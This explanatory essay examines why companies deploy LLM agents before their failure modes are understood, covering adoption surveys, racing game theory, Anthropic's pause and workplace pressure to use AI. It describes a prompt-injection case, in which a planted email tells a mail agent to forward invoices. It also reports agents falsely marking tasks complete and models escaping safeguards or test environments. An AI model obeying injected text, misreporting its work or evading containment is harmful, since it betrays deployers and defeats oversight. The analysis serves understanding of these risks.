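# Why LLM agents are deployed before their failure modes are well understood

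## What it means to deploy an agent before its failures are understood

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, combined with tools that let it act, such as a command line, a browser, a mailbox or a payment account. Whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent works through a task of many steps, any of which can change something outside the conversation. Companies and individuals now give agents access to their code, money, mail and customer records, although nobody can say with much confidence how often agents fail or in how many ways. People disagree about why this happens, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what an agent does, who controls it, and what remains unknown about its failures.

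### From an instruction to a changed system

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent failures, defines an agent as a system that receives a goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts by calling tools or other programs, observes the results, updates its plan, and repeats this process until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The survey adds that humans oversee the agent much less often than it acts.

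Suppose an office manager types that the shared drive is almost full and that the old project files should go. The model receives this message along with descriptions of three tools, which search the drive, read a file, and delete a file. The model can only produce text, so it writes a tool call, a short request in a fixed format, to search for file names containing "old". Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result, 312 matches, to the model as more text. The model's next tool call deletes all 312. It then reports, accurately, that 312 files were removed and 40 gigabytes freed. But one of the matches was a folder called "Old Street office", which contained the current lease and this month's invoices.

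The scene is invented, but Syed and colleagues include among their examples an agent that deletes active files because they match "old". A chatbot that made the same misreading would have produced a list with a wrong item on it, and the manager would probably have spotted it. The agent deleted the lease before anyone saw the mistake. If there is no backup, the lease can't be recovered, even if the error is correctly explained afterwards.

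An agent's mistakes can also compound, because each step builds on the result of the previous one. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it completes a 50-step task without error only about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). This figure is only a rough guide, since real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. They can also repeat them very fast. Syed and colleagues give another example, in which a loop makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service.

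Words like "plan" and "notice" are shorthand here. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that saying an agent plans means its output would count as planning if a person had produced it.

### Who controls what

Four parties contributed to the lost lease. The model's developer trained it and decided when to release it and after which tests. The product's developer built the software around the model and chose which tools it can call, what it may do by default, and when a permission prompt asks the user to approve the next action. The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations or offers it to customers, decided which systems and records the agent could reach and who would supervise it. The user gave the task, and users often also grant access and answer the permission prompts.

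One company or person can fill several of these roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models and also builds Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on them. A programmer who installs Claude Code on a home computer is both deployer and user, with no security department to review the installation.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, was an early attempt to sort out these responsibilities. It uses three roles: the model developer, the "system deployer" (which covers both the product's developer and its deployer), and the user. In its example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, the system deployer could have blocked purchases without explicit approval,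 and the user could have declined to let the agent make purchases. Even the airline could have required a human to confirm. Each party can therefore blame the others for not preventing the loss.

Knowledge is divided in much the same way as responsibility. The model's developer has its own test results but doesn't know about the Old Street office, while the deployer knows its own drive but has seen little of the model. A failure mode that is "not well understood" can therefore be unknown to everyone, or known to someone but not to the person granting access. In a survey of UK financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October 2026, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they classed as highly material. About a third of respondents named limited transparency into external systems as a constraint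 on adopting them, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

### What "not well understood" covers

Risk managers distinguish failure modes from risks, though people tend to conflate them in ordinary speech. Reid and colleagues define a failure mode as the specific mechanism through which a system can fail. A risk is a failure mode plus its probability and the severity of its consequences. Someone can therefore have a long list of failure modes and still know very little about the risk.

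Agents are known to sometimes mark a task as complete without having solved it. A deployer needs to know how often this will happen on its own customer tickets, with the model version it is using this month, and a general list of failures can't provide that rate. Syed and colleagues list twelve types of failure with severity ratings but no frequencies, and they stress that even the ratings are their own illustrative judgements.

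Testing can miss failures that will happen every day after deployment. If an agent falsely closes 3% of tickets, there is about a one in twenty chance that a trial of 100 tickets will include no false closures. At 1,000 tickets a day, the same agent would falsely close about 30 a day. These figures assume that the trial tickets resemble the real ones.

Some kinds of failure are known but have no dependable remedy. The standard example is prompt injection, in which text planted in material an agent reads makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. For example, an agent that sorts a company's mail might open a stranger's message that contains an instruction to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The employer's instructions and the stranger's both reach the model as text, and Syed and colleagues write that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions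 from untrusted text. The deployer can't just forbid the agent to read strangers' text, because reading it is a normal part of an agent's job.

Researchers can measure this failure. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) on which Zhan and colleagues ran 1,054 test cases against 30 agents. Attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded roughly one time in four. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so the result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Even a current figure would differ from an ordinary failure rate, because attackers choose when to strike and can keep rewording the attack until it works. Some defences train the model to give more weight to instructions from trusted positions, and others keep outside text separate from the rest. These defences intervene at different layers, and Syed and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly.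 A deployer who wants firmer protection has to limit what the agent can reach, which also makes the agent less useful.

An agent may be deployed before anyone has foreseen a whole kind of failure. Reid and colleagues point out that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. They describe a company in which one agent processes new hires, another sets up their computer access and a third sets up payroll. Suppose each passes its own tests, but the hiring agent then records a contractor as a permanent employee. The other two, built on a similar model, accept the record and act on it. To a human reviewer, the three agents' agreement looks like confirmation that the record is correct. Testing each agent alone could not have exposed this failure, because it occurs only when the agents interact.

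Reid and colleagues foresaw this failure, so strictly speaking it no longer counts as an unforeseen one. The same is true of any example that can be written down. One can at best point to failures that an earlier round of testing had no reason to look for, and infer that the current round has similar gaps.

The advice to wait until agents are better understood means different things for different kinds of failure. When a failure is known but its rate isn't, more testing would narrow down the rate. Testing would do much less about prompt injection, which still lacks a fix. And if nobody has imagined a failure, developers don't know which test to write for it.

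### From prototype to production

Developers usually expose an agent to real consequences gradually. It starts as a prototype, when someone connects a model to a few tools and tries it on their own tasks. It then moves into a sandbox, an isolated environment where developers can test it without touching live systems. There the shared drive would be a copy, so losing the lease would do no harm. A pilot follows, with real work but few users, narrow permissions and usually a person approving the important steps. The last stage is production, meaning the live systems, data and customers the organisation depends on.

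Reid and colleagues recommend this sort of staged testing, with exposure to possible harm rising at each stage. Syed and colleagues go further and propose formal gates that require evidence at each phase of an agent's life, from specification to monitoring. They say that nobody has yet validated the scheme in practice.

How carefully an agent should be deployed depends on what it will do. Syed and colleagues sort uses into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure. Looking things up is low-risk, and scheduling is moderate-risk. Deploying code and managing financial accounts are high-risk but recoverable, while healthcare and critical infrastructure are critical because the harm can be irreversible. They write that problems arise when an agent moves into a higher tier with safeguards suited to the low one, often because deployment is moving faster than risk assessment.

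The stages between prototype and production are also optional. A person who installs an agent on a laptop and connects it to their own mailbox has gone from one to the other in an afternoon. Organisations do have stages, but they often have little in place to supervise agents in production. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for a report published in January 2026, and only 21% said their organisation had a mature model for governing agents. Deloitte's description of such a model includes features such as clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and records of what it did.

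### How widely agents are in use in late 2026

The newest detailed figures come from a Bank of England and FCA survey of financial firms, in which 105 firms answered the questions about agents. DIGIT reports that 80% of them had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The authority they gave their agents was generally limited. Some 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% were using agents for sensitive work such as executing trades or initiating payments, or planned to within a year. The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, and 91 of the 196 respondents did not complete the full survey.

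Programmers show a similar pattern. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for software developers, surveyed more than 30,000 people in 2026. Among those who use AI, 66% work with coding agents, but only 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). The detailed results in *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) suggest that limited trust explains the gap. Of the respondents, 48% trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and 7% trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions.

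Figures for agent use across business as a whole depend heavily on who collects them. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that McKinsey's 1,719 respondents are not a count of all firms, as over a third of them work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. In a survey by Deloitte, which like McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, 23% of respondents reported at least moderate use of agents, and 74% expected to reach that level by 2027.

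Government statisticians report lower numbers, even though they count every kind of AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI, according to a nationally representative survey in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In Britain the share doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. That figure comes from 3,503 telephone interviews, conducted between January and April according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026).

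Every business that uses agents uses AI, so these figures give an upper bound on agent use. In the spring of 2026, at most about a fifth of American businesses were running agents, as far as the survey respondents knew. That upper bound has probably risen since. Still, agents seem to be common in large companies, in finance and among programmers, and much rarer elsewhere. Where surveys record how much authority agents have, it is usually limited.

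There are five main explanations for why people deploy agents before understanding how they fail. One is that firms that wait fall behind competitors that don't. Another is that employers and peers expect people to use agents, whatever those people think of them. Some argue that only real use can show how agents fail, so waiting would teach little. Others suspect that people become less cautious as good results accumulate. Finally, most deployments may be reasonable bets, with limited access and limited losses. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they differ on four questions: how well tests predict what agents do in real use, which risks developers act on, whether human supervision works, and whether those who deploy agents bear the losses from failures. If supervision works and deployers bear those losses, for example, it is much more plausible that most deployments are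 reasonable bets.

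## The view that competition leaves firms no time to wait

On this view, a company can be right to deploy agents it knows it doesn't understand, because its competitors will deploy theirs. A firm that waits for certainty loses customers to rivals with faster or cheaper service, along with the data those customers would have generated. Eventually it also loses the investors who want to back a leader. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, describes how, when one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, the others feel they must cut theirs. All of them end up investing less in safety than they would like, and their relative positions hardly change.

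In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of the companies that build the most capable models wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They were writing about the pace of AI research, but the same pressure would affect release dates.

Ordinary businesses hear the argument from consultants. PwC surveyed 308 American executives in April 2025 and warned that companies that stop at pilot projects would soon fall behind bolder competitors. Of the executives, 46% worried that their company was already behind. PwC, which sells help with adopting agents, dismissed the obstacles that executives ranked highest, including cybersecurity, as mostly "safe excuses".

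### A game with two firms

A small example from game theory makes the argument precise. Two firms share a market worth 100, and each has an agent it could deploy now or hold back. If only one deploys, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both deploy, or neither does, each gets 50. A firm that deploys also bears an expected loss L from its agent's failures, which is the sum of each possible failure's cost times its probability. The table gives one firm's result for each combination of choices.

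| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 50 | 30 |
| **Firm deploys** | 70 − L | 50 − L |

Deploying changes the firm's result from 50 to 70 − L if the rival waits, and from 30 to 50 − L if the rival deploys. The gain is 20 − L in both cases, so whatever the rival does, the firm does better by deploying when L is below 20 and by waiting when L is above 20.

Suppose L is 10. Both firms deploy and each ends up with 40, although each would have had 50 if both had waited. Neither firm can fix this alone, because it would drop from 40 to 30 if it went back to waiting while the other kept deploying. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It would explain how executives can sincerely believe that their industry is moving too fast and still keep deploying.

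The firms in this example know L, but most real firms don't. Suppose a firm thinks L is equally likely to be 0 or 30. With an average L of 15, deploying without testing gains it 5 on average. If it could learn L first, it would deploy if L were 0 and gain 20, and hold back if L were 30 and gain nothing, for an average of 10. Learning L is therefore worth 5. If testing takes so long that the firm loses more than 5 to its rival in the meantime, it does better to deploy without knowing L, even if it takes the risk seriously.

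The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. If customers are slow to switch and a lone deployer would take only 55 of the market, the threshold falls from 20 to 5, and an expected loss of 10 is reason enough to wait. The example also assumes that agents only move customers from one firm to another. If an agent also saves its owner 15 in costs, whatever the rival does, two firms that both deploy when L is 10 get 55 each. That is more than they would have had by waiting, so both benefit from deploying. With these savings, competition traps the firms only when L is between 15 and 35. An outsider who sees two firms deploying can't tell which situation they are in without estimating the savings and the losses.

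L covers only what the deployer itself pays, so damage that lands on customers or strangers does nothing to hold it back.

### When the danger is shared

Economists and AI researchers have built more elaborate models of the same problem, mostly about the race to create very powerful AI. An early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has n teams, each with a capability c drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety), and the team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e ("enmity") measures how much it minds losing.

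Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), so each team chooses that level of safety, or full safety if the formula gives 1 or more. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, both choose s = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they choose full safety.

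As in the two-firm game, the teams gain nothing on each other if they all cut corners, because each has a 1/n chance of winning whether all are careful or all are reckless. Enmity has the same role as the 20 points that a firm gains by going ahead, though safety is now a matter of degree. More importantly, the disaster also hurts the teams that lost the race, whereas in the two-firm game only a firm that deploys bears L.

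The two-firm game changes considerably if a disaster with an expected cost of D hits both firms as soon as either deploys. A firm whose rival has already deployed gets 30 − D by waiting and 50 − D by deploying, so it deploys however large D is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for a race to artificial general intelligence, where the size of the disaster cancels out of the decision to wait or go ahead. But if the rival has not yet deployed, the firm gets 50 by waiting and 70 − D by deploying, so it has a reason to wait if D is above 20. In that case, it is stable for both firms to wait and also for both to deploy, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

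Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar middle range in a game where two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the firms risk disaster whenever the leader's capability is ahead of that research. The only stable outcome is racing when the risk is low and restraint when it is high. In between, either outcome can be stable.

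The two papers reach different conclusions about whether rivals should know each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge raises the risk. In the two-team example above, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds once teams know their own capabilities, and stays at two thirds if they also know everyone else's. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. AI companies release new models every few months and watch one another closely, so their situation looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model.

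People seem to respond to their rivals' choices even though, in the simple two-firm game, those choices don't affect the best reply. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a typical laboratory race, taken from Domingos and Han. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, the leader at the end wins 100, and each unsafe move adds to a risk that only the company making it bears. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with human players in which the best predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one. Falling behind also encouraged unsafe play, which persisted even when the private risk was substantial. If managers behave like these players, news of a competitor's launch could prompt a deployment that the firm's own estimate of L would not justify.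 It is far from certain that they do, since a stylised game leaves out most of what a company has to consider.

### What companies say about their own haste

Many firms admit to deploying before they were ready, as would be expected if they are caught in something like this game. But these admissions come mostly from surveys paid for by companies that sell a remedy.

Monte Carlo, which sells software for monitoring data and AI systems, surveyed 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 165 build and run agents and 95 are engineering leaders (Knowles, 2026, *Survey finds firms deploy AI agents before ready*). *New Monte Carlo Research*, written for the company by Sekuj (2026), reports that 64% of respondents said their organisation had deployed agents faster than their teams felt fully prepared to support. The figure was 75% among software developers and engineers.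 Of the builders who said their organisation had moved too fast, 63% had already discovered an agent with access to data or systems they hadn't known about, and 36% couldn't disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes.

*AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), by Economist Enterprise, the business-services arm of The Economist Group, reports still higher figures. In its survey of 804 executives, 90% said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. Respondents were at vice-president level or above, in nine countries and at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. All their organisations already had agents running, so the sample left out any firm that had decided to wait. Rubrik, which sells tools that monitor agents and undo their mistakes, supported the survey.

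The security company TrendAI asked more directly about pressure. It surveyed 3,700 business and IT decision-makers in 23 countries, and 67% had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns, according to *TrendAI flags agentic AI risks in enterprise deployment* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026). One in seven described the concerns as "extreme" and said that the wish to keep up with competitors and internal demand had overridden them. Of the three surveys, this one comes closest to identifying competition as the cause. But the question covered AI in general, and the answer combines competition with internal demand, which can have other sources, such as usage targets for employees.

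All three sponsors profit from the belief that companies have lost control of their agents. They have little reason to publicise a finding that most firms were ready, or to recommend that firms stop deploying, since a firm without agents needs no tools to monitor them. It suits them to say that customers are moving too fast, can't risk slowing down, and should buy the sponsors' products. Monte Carlo's report comes close to this. Sekuj writes that the company is "not arguing for a slowdown", since organisations that pause while others ship "face their own consequences", and recommends investing in better monitoring. This doesn't make the percentages false, but it does mean that the sponsors had an interest in how the questions were worded and which answers made the headline. The wording matters because a team that is merely short of staff can feel less than "fully prepared to support" an agent.

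One of Monte Carlo's less prominent results is also hard to reconcile with the view that competition sets the pace of deployment. Knowles reports that firms in which engineers and leaders explicitly shared responsibility for agent failures felt less pressure to deploy quickly. At those firms, 22% of respondents expected to rebuild systems they had already shipped, compared with 70% where engineers alone were responsible. Careful firms may be more likely to share responsibility, but if competition alone set the pace, a firm's internal arrangements should make little difference.

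Organisations without a monitoring product to sell offer less direct evidence. The analyst firm Forrester interviewed people who build agent systems and examined its own survey data. Its report, *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), found that only a small minority of companies have agents in meaningful production beyond what it calls "agentish" chatbots. Among Monte Carlo's respondents, by contrast, 46% reported full production and another 39% limited production. Part of the gap must come from differences in what people count as an agent. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, very few financial firms had given agents broad autonomy. Neither the Forrester finding nor the Bank of England and FCA finding measures readiness directly, but both suggest that many firms that feel hurried still tightly restrict their agents.

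Many firms don't seem to feel hurried. In PwC's survey, 18% of executives said their companies used no agents, and they ranked the lack of a clear use or business value as the top reason. Such a firm gains almost nothing by deploying first, so even a small L is enough to make it wait. The same may be true of many of the American businesses that use no AI.

### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, announced two main delays in training and releasing new models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to protect the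 model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous uses. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei describing "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment".

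Firms may have more choice than they admit. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. No safety or security incident had forced the delay. OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, but after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

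Amodei also argues that caution can bring commercial benefits. He writes that some recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that when they tell the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in it. If customers behave similarly, a firm that waits gives up less than in the two-firm game. Investors didn't punish this delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But the stock had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, so the rise is weak evidence that investors reward waiting.

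On the other reading, Anthropic gave up little by delaying and could bear the loss more easily than most firms. It had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and its existing models stayed on sale. Karpf (2026) also pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slower pace.

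Critics also doubt that the pretraining delay will slow progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports AI Futures Project forecasts in which it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects more from Anthropic's trial rule against using a new frontier model for research on future models' capabilities in the first 14 days after training it. He estimates that keeping this rule through the coming years of rapid progress might delay major milestones by two to four weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is less impressed, and compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

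In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress for rules that would slow every company. A firm in the two-firm game with L at 10 would also ask for such rules, because it loses 10 by waiting alone and gains 10 if a law makes both firms wait. Anthropic had earlier made the competitive argument itself, saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary on the first essay).

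The pause shows that a firm can sometimes wait, but it is consistent with the two-firm game, in which waiting is the right choice once the expected loss exceeds the advantage of going first. Anthropic may well have been in that position. Johnson notes that over the summer, models from several companies, including Anthropic, had escaped their internal testing environments, which would raise any developer's estimate of L. A company in the lead may also have less to gain from a few extra weeks. The episode doesn't show whether a company that was behind, or short of money, would have done the same.

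Anthropic held back new models because it judged its filters against misuse too weak. That decision does not show whether it would delay a release because agents built on the model sometimes delete the wrong files. The developer's expected loss from such failures is probably much smaller.

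## The view that people adopt agents because those around them do

Employees bear only part of their company's losses. A programmer who uses an agent on the company's code may get a better performance review, while most of the harm from the agent's mistakes falls on the company. Staff could therefore adopt agents faster than is good for their firm, even if the firm had no competitors. On this view, they do so partly because employers reward it and partly because people who can't yet judge a new tool treat their colleagues' use of it as evidence that it works.

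### Amazon's leaderboard

In November 2025, two senior vice presidents at Amazon told staff that the company's own Kiro was now the recommended AI coding tool, according to The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Amazon also set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Early in 2026, it began tracking employees' token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*.

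Language models process text in pieces called tokens, each about four characters long. Counting tokens favours agents over chatbots, because an agent typically passes its whole history back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model has processed about 1.3 million by the end of a 50-step task, compared with perhaps 1,000 for a single question. The easiest way to get a high count is therefore to leave agents running for a long time, when people are least likely to be checking them.

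One Amazon leaderboard, KiroRank, scored employees on their activity in Kiro. In May the Financial Times reported that some were running agents on needless tasks to climb it. Some staff inflated their token counts with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents that can trigger code deployments, sort email and act in Slack. Amazon had told employees that their token use would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers watched it anyway, according to *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026). One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

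Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May 2026. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. He said that the leaderboard's makers had meant well but that it had created extra costs. In its official announcement, Amazon instead said that the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. The company also said that it discourages measuring developers' productivity by tokens, and that KiroRank was only a beta that some employees used, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'We may be flying blind'*. If so, the gaming may have involved only a small part of the workforce.

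The company has since changed its measures but not dropped them. It now tracks "normalized deployments", which The Decoder describes as AI-generated code that is useful. In October, Terkowitz called measures such as token counts "deeply flawed" in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026), but added that they correlate well with the results that matter. According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), he also advised managers to find out whether the heaviest AI users on their teams are producing more, and why the lightest use AI so little. Terkowitz assured engineers that work which doesn't benefit from AI is "a finding, not a failing", but an engineer who avoids agents can still expect to be asked why.

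The episode is good evidence that some people run agents for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. It is weaker evidence that pressure leads people to take dangerous risks, since the harm Amazon acknowledged was wasted money, and someone who only wants to use up tokens can pick a harmless task. Some of the demand also came from employees. Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that they kept asking for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude until the company gave in. People who used agents only to satisfy their managers would have had little reason to ask for better ones.

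### Rankings, reviews and promotions elsewhere

A Meta employee built a similar leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", which awarded titles such as "Token Legend" to the company's heaviest users. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that some staff left agents working for hours to raise their totals. The top user averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. The employee took the ranking down two days after the press reported on it. Meta said it had not asked for this, but it has its own token dashboard for engineers and had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. OpenAI has a leaderboard too. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

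Consulting firms have tied careers to AI use more formally. Accenture staff must use its AI tools if they want promotion, its chief executive, Julie Sweet, said in an interview described in Rogelberg's *'If you want to get promoted, you've got to do the things'* (2026). The company tracks how often some senior employees log in each week, according to TechRepublic's *Accenture Ties Promotions to AI Adoption* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the rule exempts staff in 12 European countries and those working on US federal contracts. KPMG began assessing AI use in its 2026 performance reviews, according to Bloomberg's *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews* (2025). Microsoft and Google also consider AI use in reviews, according to the careers site Built In.

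Employers have a reasonable case for pushing. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive, though he thought Amazon's ranking was unhealthy. Someone who spends a week learning a tool gives up the whole week, while colleagues share the benefit, so people left to themselves may experiment too little. Sweet compares Accenture's rule to requiring staff to use a computer, which nobody would call coercion.

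Whether such a rule encourages risky deployment depends on what it rewards. An employee can meet a weekly target by asking a chatbot to explain some code, without giving an agent access to anything. A rule that rewards volume pushes people towards agents that run for longer and do more. Neither kind of rule accounts for damage. Osmonbekov reports that Toby Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify and has called using AI "a baseline expectation", now complains of "slop grenades", AI-written emails and code that colleagues have to review.

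Surveys suggest that many workers feel some pressure to use AI. SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026) found that 45% of entry-level and early-career workers do. In a survey of more than 1,000 American professionals by the recruitment firm Howdy.com, one in five felt pressured to use AI when they were unsure about it. One in six sometimes pretended to use it, though most agreed with their leaders' approach to AI, according to HR Dive. Both surveys covered AI in general, so they don't show how many people gave an agent access they would rather have withheld.

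### Pressure to show a return

Managers also face pressure to justify what their company spends on agents. In June 2026 the research firm Censuswide surveyed 1,505 finance chiefs and other senior finance leaders for Avalara, a tax software company. Half reported significant career pressure to show quickly that agents were paying off, and another 42% reported moderate pressure, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?*. About 70% said their focus was mostly or entirely on speed, while 7% put governance first, and 36% had nobody specifically responsible for understanding how their agents work.

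Like Monte Carlo and Rubrik, Avalara sells a remedy for the problem its survey describes. It sells agents for tax and compliance work, and its chief executive, Hugo Sarrazin, writes in the foreword to Avalara's *Agents of Change* that he doesn't "believe the answer is to slow down". Every survey respondent had deployed, piloted or actively evaluated agents in the previous year.

Pressure to show a return may also be healthier than pressure to use tokens, because a manager who has to show savings has a reason to drop an agent that produces none. But savings in staff hours show up within a quarter, whereas a rare and expensive error may take years to appear, and the manager may have been promoted by then. Even so, most of these leaders had not given their agents much freedom. In six of the seven business processes the survey covered, fewer than 15% let agents act autonomously, and the most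 common arrangement in all seven was for the agent to make a recommendation that a person had to approve.

### How sensible people can all copy a mistake

People also copy one another without being pressed to. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change* (1992), by the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, showed how a group of sensible people can end up making the same mistake through a process they called an informational cascade. It occurs when people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose, but not what those people knew.

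Suppose a new agent is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person tries it briefly before deciding whether to adopt it. The trial gives the right answer 70% of the time. Ann goes first and has only her own trial to go on, so she adopts the agent if her trial goes well. Ben sees that she adopted it and infers that her trial went well. If his own trial also goes well, he adopts it too. If it goes badly, the two trials cancel out and he tosses a coin.

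Carla then sees that Ann and Ben have both adopted the agent, but her own trial goes badly. If the agent is good, the chance that both adopt is 0.7 × 0.85, or about 60%, where 0.85 is Ben's 70% chance of a good trial plus half of his 30% chance of a bad one. If the agent is bad, the chance is 0.3 × 0.65, or about 20%. The two adoptions therefore favour "good" by about three to one, while Carla's bad trial favours "bad" by only 7 to 3. Together they give a 57% chance that the agent is good, so she adopts it despite her bad trial.

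Since Carla would have adopted the agent whatever her trial showed, Dan learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was, and so is everyone after him. A thousand people may use the agent based on only the first two trials. If the agent is bad, the first two people both adopt it about one time in five. Sometimes the first two disagree and the process starts again with the next pair, which raises the overall chance that everyone eventually settles on the bad agent to about one in four.

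Carla's decision is still reasonable. If everyone relied only on their own trial, 30% would adopt a bad agent, and copying makes her slightly less likely than that to be wrong. But copying also leads people to make the same mistake, and the group wastes almost everything its members learned. If a hundred people had published their trial results, the majority of those results would almost certainly have been right.

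Cascades are also fragile. If one more bad trial, as reliable as the others, became public after Ann and Ben had adopted, Carla would go back to following her own evidence. Terkowitz has asked engineers to document where AI doesn't help and share this with their peers, which could have the same effect at Amazon if they feel safe doing so.

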